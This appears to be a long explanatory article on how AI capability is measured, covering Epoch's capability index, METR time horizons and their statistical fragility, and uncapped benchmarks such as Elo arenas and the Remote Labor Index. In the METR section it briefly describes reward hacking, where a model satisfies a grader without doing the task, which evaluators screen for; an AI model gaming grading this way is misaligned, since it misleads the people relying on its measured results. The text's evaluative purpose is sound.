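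The ECI formula has no maximum, as Epoch writes, but the rule about scores between 0.1 and 0.9 creates a practical limit. A model's expected score passes 90% at an ECI of about 156 on ARC-AGI and about 173 on WeirdML, so a model at 174 would be expected to score above 90% on both. If it scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks, it would get no ECI. The rule is sensible, because such a model's ECI would rest on almost no evidence.

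Small technical decisions also matter near the ceiling. The distribution that Epoch uses for scores can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch enters a perfect score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI's curve, 99.9% corresponds to an index of 178, while 99.99% would correspond to 189. The model's answers give no basis for choosing between the two figures, though the fit also takes into account the model's other results, which limits the effect of the choice.

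Faulty answer keys push the index in the opposite direction. If a benchmark has ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope but 3% of its keys are wrong, a flawless model scores 97%, which corresponds to an index of 162. Unless someone corrects for the wrong keys, that benchmark will lower the estimated index of every model above 162.

Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. The estimate improves once several models start to succeed, but on recent benchmarks the best models have often approached the ceiling soon afterward.

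### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true in the sense that, on a given benchmark, five more index points multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever it started. That factor is about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

As with school scales, that regularity comes from the formula, not from the scores. Epoch also notes that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

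The size of a point is also less certain at the top. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, more than the 20 points between the two anchors. If the real distance between the anchors were 10% greater than the estimate, with everything else unchanged, Fable 5.2 would be at about 172. The credible intervals include this uncertainty because Epoch rescales each draw separately. But every draw uses the same formula, so the intervals leave out any error from curves that have the wrong shape.

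The way questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the index. Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because question-level results are often unavailable. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no answer had changed.

### Is one dimension enough?

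A single scale implies that a model with a higher index should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. Some exceptions look too large to be noise. Claude Opus 4.5, with an index of 152, scored 14% on Chess Puzzles, while an OpenAI model released in October 2025, with an index of 151, scored 48%. To explain that difference, the OpenAI model would need to lead by about eight index points if Chess Puzzles had a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, or by about 22 if it had WeirdML's slope.

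Which model leads also depends on the field. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, scaled to match the general one. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it in software engineering (164 to 167). GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record. Which of the two models is more capable therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

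Ho and colleagues tested how well one number could summarize a model's capability, knowing it was a simplification. It worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, which the paper cites, found two main components in nearly the same data: general capability and what he called "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

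Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the question on individual answers. They took more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks, and compared six possible structures of ability. One was a single general ability. Another, called a bifactor structure, added a separate ability for each benchmark. They used each structure to predict answers they had left out when fitting it. The predictions ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time with the single ability and 95% of the time with the bifactor structure.

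So benchmark scores reflect a strong general factor plus something specific to each benchmark. This makes a long-run trend in the ECI more trustworthy than a small gap between two leading models. A model's strengths on particular benchmarks tend to average out over all 41, but much less so when only a few benchmarks still separate the models.

Even the bifactor structure didn't fully explain how closely some questions were related. Hardy and colleagues also warn of pseudo-replication. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide far less independent evidence than 4,000 people would. The leaderboard may also be a poor guide to the frontier because it contains no closed models.

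### When the estimates themselves are unreliable

Methods from school testing usually assume many test-takers, a moderate number of questions and a smooth spread of ability. AI benchmarks often have few models, thousands of questions and abilities that cluster in groups. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well these methods work with data like this. They took realistic question parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, and simulated answers under 18,000 conditions and three item response models. Since they had set the true values themselves, they could check how well each estimator recovered them.

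They compared four estimators. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of ability, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, as Epoch's method does. Variational inference replaces the full calculation with a simpler approximation, and a "pseudo-Siamese" estimator uses neural networks. The classical estimators sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The scalable ones handled them, but their rankings and their estimates for individual questions were unreliable when the set of models was small or unusually distributed.

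A small example shows why clustering does harm. Suppose ten weak models with an ability of −2 and ten strong ones with an ability of 2 answer a question with a discrimination of 3. The chance that all the weak models fail and all the strong ones pass is 95% if the question's difficulty is 0, and 61% if it is 1 or −1. A tester who sees this result can hardly tell which difficulty is right. But a new model with an ability of 0.5 would have an 82% chance of passing if the difficulty is 0, and an 18% chance if it is 1.

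The ECI avoids part of this. It has only 41 benchmarks to fit, so the slower method is practical, and its flat starting assumptions don't require abilities to follow a bell curve. But it still has few models at the top. Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models at its release and now ranks 61st of 240, but only a handful of the models above it score near 174. Those few determine the estimated difficulty and slope of the hardest benchmarks.

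Other evidence on stability is more encouraging. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions using 72 models, then repeated this 1,000 times with samples of 72 from a pool of 122. The new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination, so swapping some models for others barely changed which questions looked hard. This test was less demanding than those of Jiang and colleagues, because the pool included the original 72 models and each sample reused many of them.

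Changing the questions' language is a harsher test. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages, and general-knowledge questions in seven. They fitted item response models to each language separately and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that every language puts the questions in the same order. For the mathematics problems, agreement on difficulty was 0.54 in the simplest item response model. Agreement on discrimination was only 0.19 in the two-parameter version; eleven unrelated orderings would give about 0.09.

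Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular questions that became harder or easier in translation, even after they accounted for some languages being harder overall. This is another case of differential item functioning, here between versions of a question. Discrimination determines how much a test counts at each level of ability, and a value estimated in one setting may not hold in another. Their results don't show that the ECI's benchmark slopes are wrong, though, since a benchmark averages over many questions.

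### Placing people on the scale

An index of 174 would mean more if readers knew where a human expert falls. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to find out by adding groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were models, with scores from published studies. These values are in the paper's units, not ECI points:

| Group | Estimated capability | Position among models |
|---|---|---|
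| Average human | 0.55 | Passed in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

The ranking looks right, but the lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get it. With all 38, average people ranked above experts. Researchers had tested average people mostly on common-sense and visual tasks, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI models. The scale rates a task as harder the more often models fail it, so average people got a lot of credit for these tasks. Experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and scored lower on them.

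Better data would help, as the lab acknowledges, because most groups have only two to four scores. When the lab filled some of the gaps with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. But more data would not solve the basic problem, which is that a single scale needs tasks to have roughly the same order of difficulty for people and for models. Seventh graders and high school students largely met that condition on the SAT, but people and language models meet it only on a selected set of technical tests.

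The top of the human scale is the least certain part. The "top performer" tier is based on two scores of 90%, one from GeoBench's best human player and the other from a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. At that level, a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. For example, on a curve as shallow as WeirdML's, scoring 95% instead of 90% corresponds to a difference of nine ECI points. The lab forecast that models would reach this tier in October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but that date is at least as uncertain as the two scores that define the tier.

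The lab adds that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can replace them at work, and Epoch's own tests support this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

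## Can human working time serve as a scale for AI capability?

An ECI of 174 places a model above others but doesn't show how much work the model could take over. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, uses a more familiar unit, the time skilled people need for the same work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which has a time horizon of about four minutes. This means it succeeds roughly half the time on software tasks that take a professional four minutes.

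In item response theory, the zero and the unit of the ability scale are arbitrary. METR instead expresses ability in minutes and hours of human working time. This works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and if the relationship between human time and difficulty for models stays the same from short tasks to long ones.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade each one pass or fail. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to finish them as quickly as they can. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. By Nguyen and Fithian's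 count, 29% of the tasks have no usable times, and METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

METR then runs each model on each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the marking program without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes people time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. METR sets each task's difficulty by the time people take, while an ordinary item response model infers it from the test-takers' answers.

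Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

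### What "half the time" means

A model with a twelve-hour horizon has about a 50% average success rate on tasks that take people twelve hours. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Their success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

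Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run passed or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore do some two-hour tasks but not others, and rerunning it on a task it failed will often not help.

METR's task times are for people who start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. A task must also be one coherent piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times.

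### How the tasks ran out

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, describes even the expanded set as "nearly saturated".

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's result as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

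The interval reaches much further up than down because the set contains no task longer than 30 hours. At that length, the curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts success 37% of the time. To find the task length at which a model stops succeeding, METR needs tasks that the model nearly always fails, and it had very few of these for Opus 4.6. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI" might soon be obsolete.

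On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its original chart, the last model to appear there, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) tried a quicker method on Claude Mythos 5, giving it 38 of the hardest software tasks only to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a limit.

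Longer tasks are expensive to make because somebody has to time people doing them. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, more than a year and a half for one full-time employee, even if every attempt succeeded.

### How much the result depends on the analysis

When a model can complete almost all of the available tasks, small decisions about the calculation start to matter, as they do with extended IQ norms. Barry examined these decisions in a March 2026 research note for METR.

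The note followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's fitting program, which had penalized large values of β (a technique called regularization) and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty on March 3 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve in a similar way. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a one-minute task, but real models occasionally do. The fit penalizes such unlikely failures heavily, and flattening the whole curve reduces the penalty. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours.

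The table shows how this can happen. The second curve uses the β of about 0.95 that Barry's two results imply.

| Human time for the task | Success with h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | Success with h = 9 hours, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

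The curves nearly agree at four hours and move apart on longer tasks. A failure on a one-minute task can therefore raise the estimate of what a model can do in a day.

Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the results for that family. The best predictions came from a simpler version of METR's formula that gives every model the same β.

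The human times are uncertain too. According to Barry's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts helps, but the longest recorded times are still likely to be overestimates because of regression toward the mean. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

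To estimate by how much, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But this method is an extrapolation, and the individual simulations varied widely. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

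A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and most models have about the same 50% horizon with or without them. Opus 4.6 was an exception because it did extremely well on the public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never completed.

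| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks, METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these alternatives are below the headline figure. All but one are inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the other is at its edge. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The choice of tasks alone often leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

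### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's chart is known mainly for showing that time horizons have grown exponentially, so readers usually count progress in doublings. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes as many doublings as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the two steps are equal gains in capability only if a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same amount of difficulty for a model.

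METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data by replacing the line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend wherever the data required but never go down. Barry had tried something similar with a separate curve for each model, but it had not beaten the simpler methods. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all 26 models, so every model's results helped determine its shape.

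Nguyen and Fithian fitted the shared curve in two ways. The simpler version puts the curve straight into METR's formula. The other also gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its human time and partly on how the models did on it. This version allows for related tasks being similarly hard and for repeated runs tending to end the same way. They tested both versions by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. On all twelve measures of accuracy, both did better than the shared-β formula that had done best in Barry's comparison.

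The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes them 4. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

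An increase from 2 minutes to 30 is almost four doublings. Models that improved at a steady rate would cross this range quickly, and METR's chart would show a burst of progress even though the rate of improvement hadn't changed. If the curve were unusually steep somewhere else, the same models would seem to stall there.

The second method also gives each model an ability score that isn't converted into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost match METR's published horizons, and they are closer to them than the new horizon estimates are. METR's straight-line method may therefore have measured general ability on these tasks fairly well, while expressing it in hours that are only approximately right.

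Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect it to stay straight. It may have another flat stretch between a week and a month, and a doubling within that range would then mean very little.

### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons

One kind of error, mistakes in the human times, has little effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed a good deal more.

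METR's testers also sometimes fail, and leaving out their failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who give up would often have needed the longest. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowers them. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6 and could simply be multiplied, its horizon would be 6% to 18% below METR's figure.

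A more general error, as large as the typical difference between two testers, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would not change, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but a model with an 8-hour horizon would still be three doublings ahead of one with a 1-hour horizon.

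The doubling time would change only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Suppose that horizons seem to rise from 1 hour to 16 in twenty months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. If the hardest tasks would really take a typical professional twice as long, the rise is from 1 hour to 32, and the doubling time is four months.

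The reanalysis kept METR's assumption about how difficulty rises with time, so it does not address Nguyen and Fithian's objection. The growth rate in hours may be accurate even if an hour does not represent the same amount of difficulty across the scale.

### Realism and gaming

Other critics accept the statistics but doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. It notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those closer to the untidy conditions of ordinary jobs.

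METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve goals that no program can check and work with other people. METR reports that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. It therefore says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's eight-hour day.

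Results from other fields support the same caution. In a follow-up on nine benchmarks from areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time may not work as a scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time hardly predicted success on questions about videos, and a later study that found the same weakness across a broad range of paid work.

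But the chart can also understate what models can do. Cotra mentions agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, but they suit AI agents because the specification is extremely precise and an agent can keep checking its work against it. A model with a twelve-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of months on a compiler and minutes on a job with vague instructions.

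Developers could also game the measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection whose makers published a short description of every task. When the critique appeared, only 14 of METR's tasks were 1.5 to 3.5 hours long, and most of the HCAST tasks of that length were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A developer could generate practice material for these skills or pay a data company to do it. With so few tasks, a small improvement would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

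METR can only partly answer this critique. About 85% of its tasks are private, and leaving out the public ones usually makes little difference. When Opus 4.6 was an exception, METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. This is reasonable evidence against copying, but the critique is about practice on similar tasks, and keeping the exact questions private doesn't prevent that. Companies also have good commercial reasons to train models in programming and cybersecurity, so some of this practice produces real skill and inflates the horizon only as a measure of ability in other areas.

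### The November 2026 update

METR published results on harder tasks on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. An appendix describes how METR modeled a second capability measure, the MCI.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. This gives the strongest models room to fail, which the old set no longer did. But METR has to rely more on estimates of task length as tasks get longer. On the old tasks, one in five expert estimates was off by more than a factor of four.

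Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, which gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. METR's follow-up on nine benchmarks had put it at seven months in July 2025. Even with an agreed growth rate, the old chart is a poor guide to where the best models stood by November, because estimates of the starting point differ. At one doubling every four months, the nine months from February to November contain two and a quarter doublings. That gives about 57 hours if Opus 4.6 started at METR's February estimate of 12 hours, and about 24 hours if it started at Barry's lowest estimate of 5 hours 9 minutes.

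Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard it is to extend the old scale. In January she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on tasks like those in the old set. She also doubted that METR could create enough such tasks to test the new guess.

### Tasks that take months and tasks that need judgment

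Even with an unlimited budget for testers, METR might have trouble extending the scale to months. Cotra argues that long tasks may not be a distinct kind of task. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But a month-long software project can usually be split into parts, so a team will often finish it sooner than one person could. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred 30-second questions, which takes most of an hour but is no harder than its hardest question.

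If all long projects were like this, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Its horizon would jump from weeks to years without much change in the model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that need no shared understanding might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need, rather than one person. That would give a low score to projects that are long only because they contain a lot of separate work.

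Time is also a poor guide to tasks that depend on judgment. How long a researcher takes to choose between two projects has little to do with whether she chooses well. The November update therefore includes open-ended tasks from AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

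These results match what METR saw in June, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task alongside the 38 software tasks. The model had solved problems no public model had solved before, but it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

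Progress on tasks like these is hard to quantify. If METR's researchers reject every design, the exercise can't show which models came close. Once models design evaluations better than the researchers do, the researchers may not be able to tell which design is best.

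## Which tasks have no ceiling, and who can mark them?

METR's original tasks could no longer measure the best models because the longest would take a person 30 hours, and a model can do no better than pass it. Evaluators can instead use tasks that have no top score. Four kinds are common, and each has a less obvious limit:

| Kind of task | What the number means | What it is measured against | Where it stops separating models |
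|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head comparison | How often judges prefer one model's answers to another's | The models, prompts and judges in the pool | When judges can't tell which answer is better |
| Optimization | How far a model has improved a quantity such as speed | A starting value or a previous record | Near the best value that physics or mathematics allows |
| Paid work | Share of projects on which the result at least matches a professional's | All the projects in the set | When models match the professional on nearly all of them |
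| Unsolved problems | How many problems a model resolves | Ideally, every problem it tried | When the solvable problems run out, or when all models fail the rest |

### Head-to-head ratings

In a head-to-head test, judges see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into ratings. It gives each model a strength p, and assumes that model A beats model B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a rating R is 400 × log₁₀(p) plus a constant. The formula then becomes

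P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and P is 1/1.1, or about 91%, so A wins ten comparisons for each one it loses. With a 100-point lead, A wins 64% of the time, and with a 20-point lead, 53%.

Rating models on head-to-head results uses the simplest item response model, with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. The ratings have no maximum, because each stronger model that joins the pool is a harder opponent, whereas a fixed question never gets harder. The zero point is arbitrary, as on other item response scales, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings.

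Judges' ability to tell two answers apart limits how large a lead a model can show. Suppose model A's answer is always better than model B's, but judges see the difference in only 20% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. A then wins 60% of the time and leads by 70 Elo points. If judges see the difference in only 5% of comparisons, A wins 52.5% of the time and leads by 17 points. Testers would also need about 1,600 votes, instead of 100, to distinguish A's lead from chance.

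Judges may also prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model does in long tasks with real consequences. Everyday questions, such as a request for a cake recipe, are unlikely to reveal which model knows more tax law.

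Companies can also influence which results count. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several variants of a model privately and submit only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. This practice violates the Bradley-Terry calculation's assumption that the results are an unbiased sample. In a simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private variants in the real arena, where submitting several could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

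Luck can explain only part of a 100-point gain. The best of ten equally good variants will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above their true rating, which is 15 points if the standard error is 10. To gain 100 points by picking the best of ten, a company would need variants whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, argued similarly in its reply that a company that picks its best variant is picking a better model.

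But "better" here means preferred by the arena's voters. The arena also showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models, so the makers of closed models got more data on what voters like. Eighteen months later, *Why machines will still not rule the world* treats these distortions as a reason to distrust the ratings.

### Optimization tasks

In an optimization task, the score is a quantity that the model tries to maximize or minimize, such as the running time of a program or the loss (prediction error) of a neural network it has trained. A computer can usually measure the result without a human judge, and a model may be able to beat the best human result. RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, gives the starting solution a score of 0 and an expert's reference solution a score of 1, and a model can score above 1.

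Gains become hard to compare near a limit. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 40 milliseconds to move the data, however good the code is. The table shows how three improved versions compare under that limit, and how they would compare if the real limit were 20 milliseconds.

| Running time | Speed-up | Avoidable time removed (limit 40 ms) | Avoidable time removed (limit 20 ms) |
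|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 2.0× | 83% | 63% |
| 45 ms | 2.2× | 92% | 69% |
| 41 ms | 2.4× | 98% | 74% |

The step from 45 to 41 milliseconds adds only 0.2 to the speed-up. That is unremarkable if the limit is 20 milliseconds. If the limit is 40, the step removes four-fifths of the remaining avoidable time and may have taken more skill than all the earlier improvements combined. Ordinary variation between runs may then be larger than the 1 millisecond left, which would make the order of the leading models mostly luck.

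Evaluators often don't know the best possible score on a task. For example, a language model's loss can't fall to zero, because part of any text is unpredictable. Cutting the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 removes a third of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 1.7, and two-thirds if the minimum is 1.85.

Some tasks have a ceiling that can be proved mathematically. Five items can be arranged in 120 orders, and six yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 64 of them, so any method of sorting five items by comparison needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. Methods that need only seven exist, so a model that finds one has reached the ceiling.

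Other problems have no known maximum score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems includes a search for elliptic curves of large rank. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation from number theory, and its rank is, roughly, how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. The record stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when two mathematicians found a curve of rank at least 29. Nearly every attempt at such a problem scores nothing. Mathematicians have long disagreed about whether ranks have an upper limit, so nobody knows how much higher the record could go.

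### Paid work

Some evaluators judge AI work by whether a client who commissioned it could use it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects come from fields such as architecture, product design, game development and video. Each consists of the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630, but the medians were about 11.5 hours and $200.

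Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. According to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% on July 1, 2026, up from the previous record of 4.17%. On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The standard error is about three points, so chance can't explain a lead of about 20 points.

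If the judges' standard stayed the same, most of the apparent acceleration after July comes from measuring progress in percentage points. The success rate rose by 1.7 points a month before July and 5.9 a month afterwards, but the same improvement adds more points in the middle of the range than near zero. The odds of success, which allow for this, rose by about 29% a month before July and 35% a month afterwards.

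The index has a ceiling at the freelancer's level of quality, because work that just matches the freelancer's counts as much as work that is far better. Human-level work would also score below 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did every project and the judges never called a tie, the second would beat the first only half the time. Ties count as successes, so the real figure would be higher than 50%, but testers would have to hire a second group of freelancers to find out how much higher. Until they do, it isn't clear how far 41.3% is from ordinary professional work.

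Mazeika and colleagues partly avoid this ceiling with a second score. Judges compare agents' results with one another and with the freelancer's, and their votes produce an Elo rating on which the freelancer scores 1,000. An agent can score above 1,000, at least while the judges can tell excellent work from good work.

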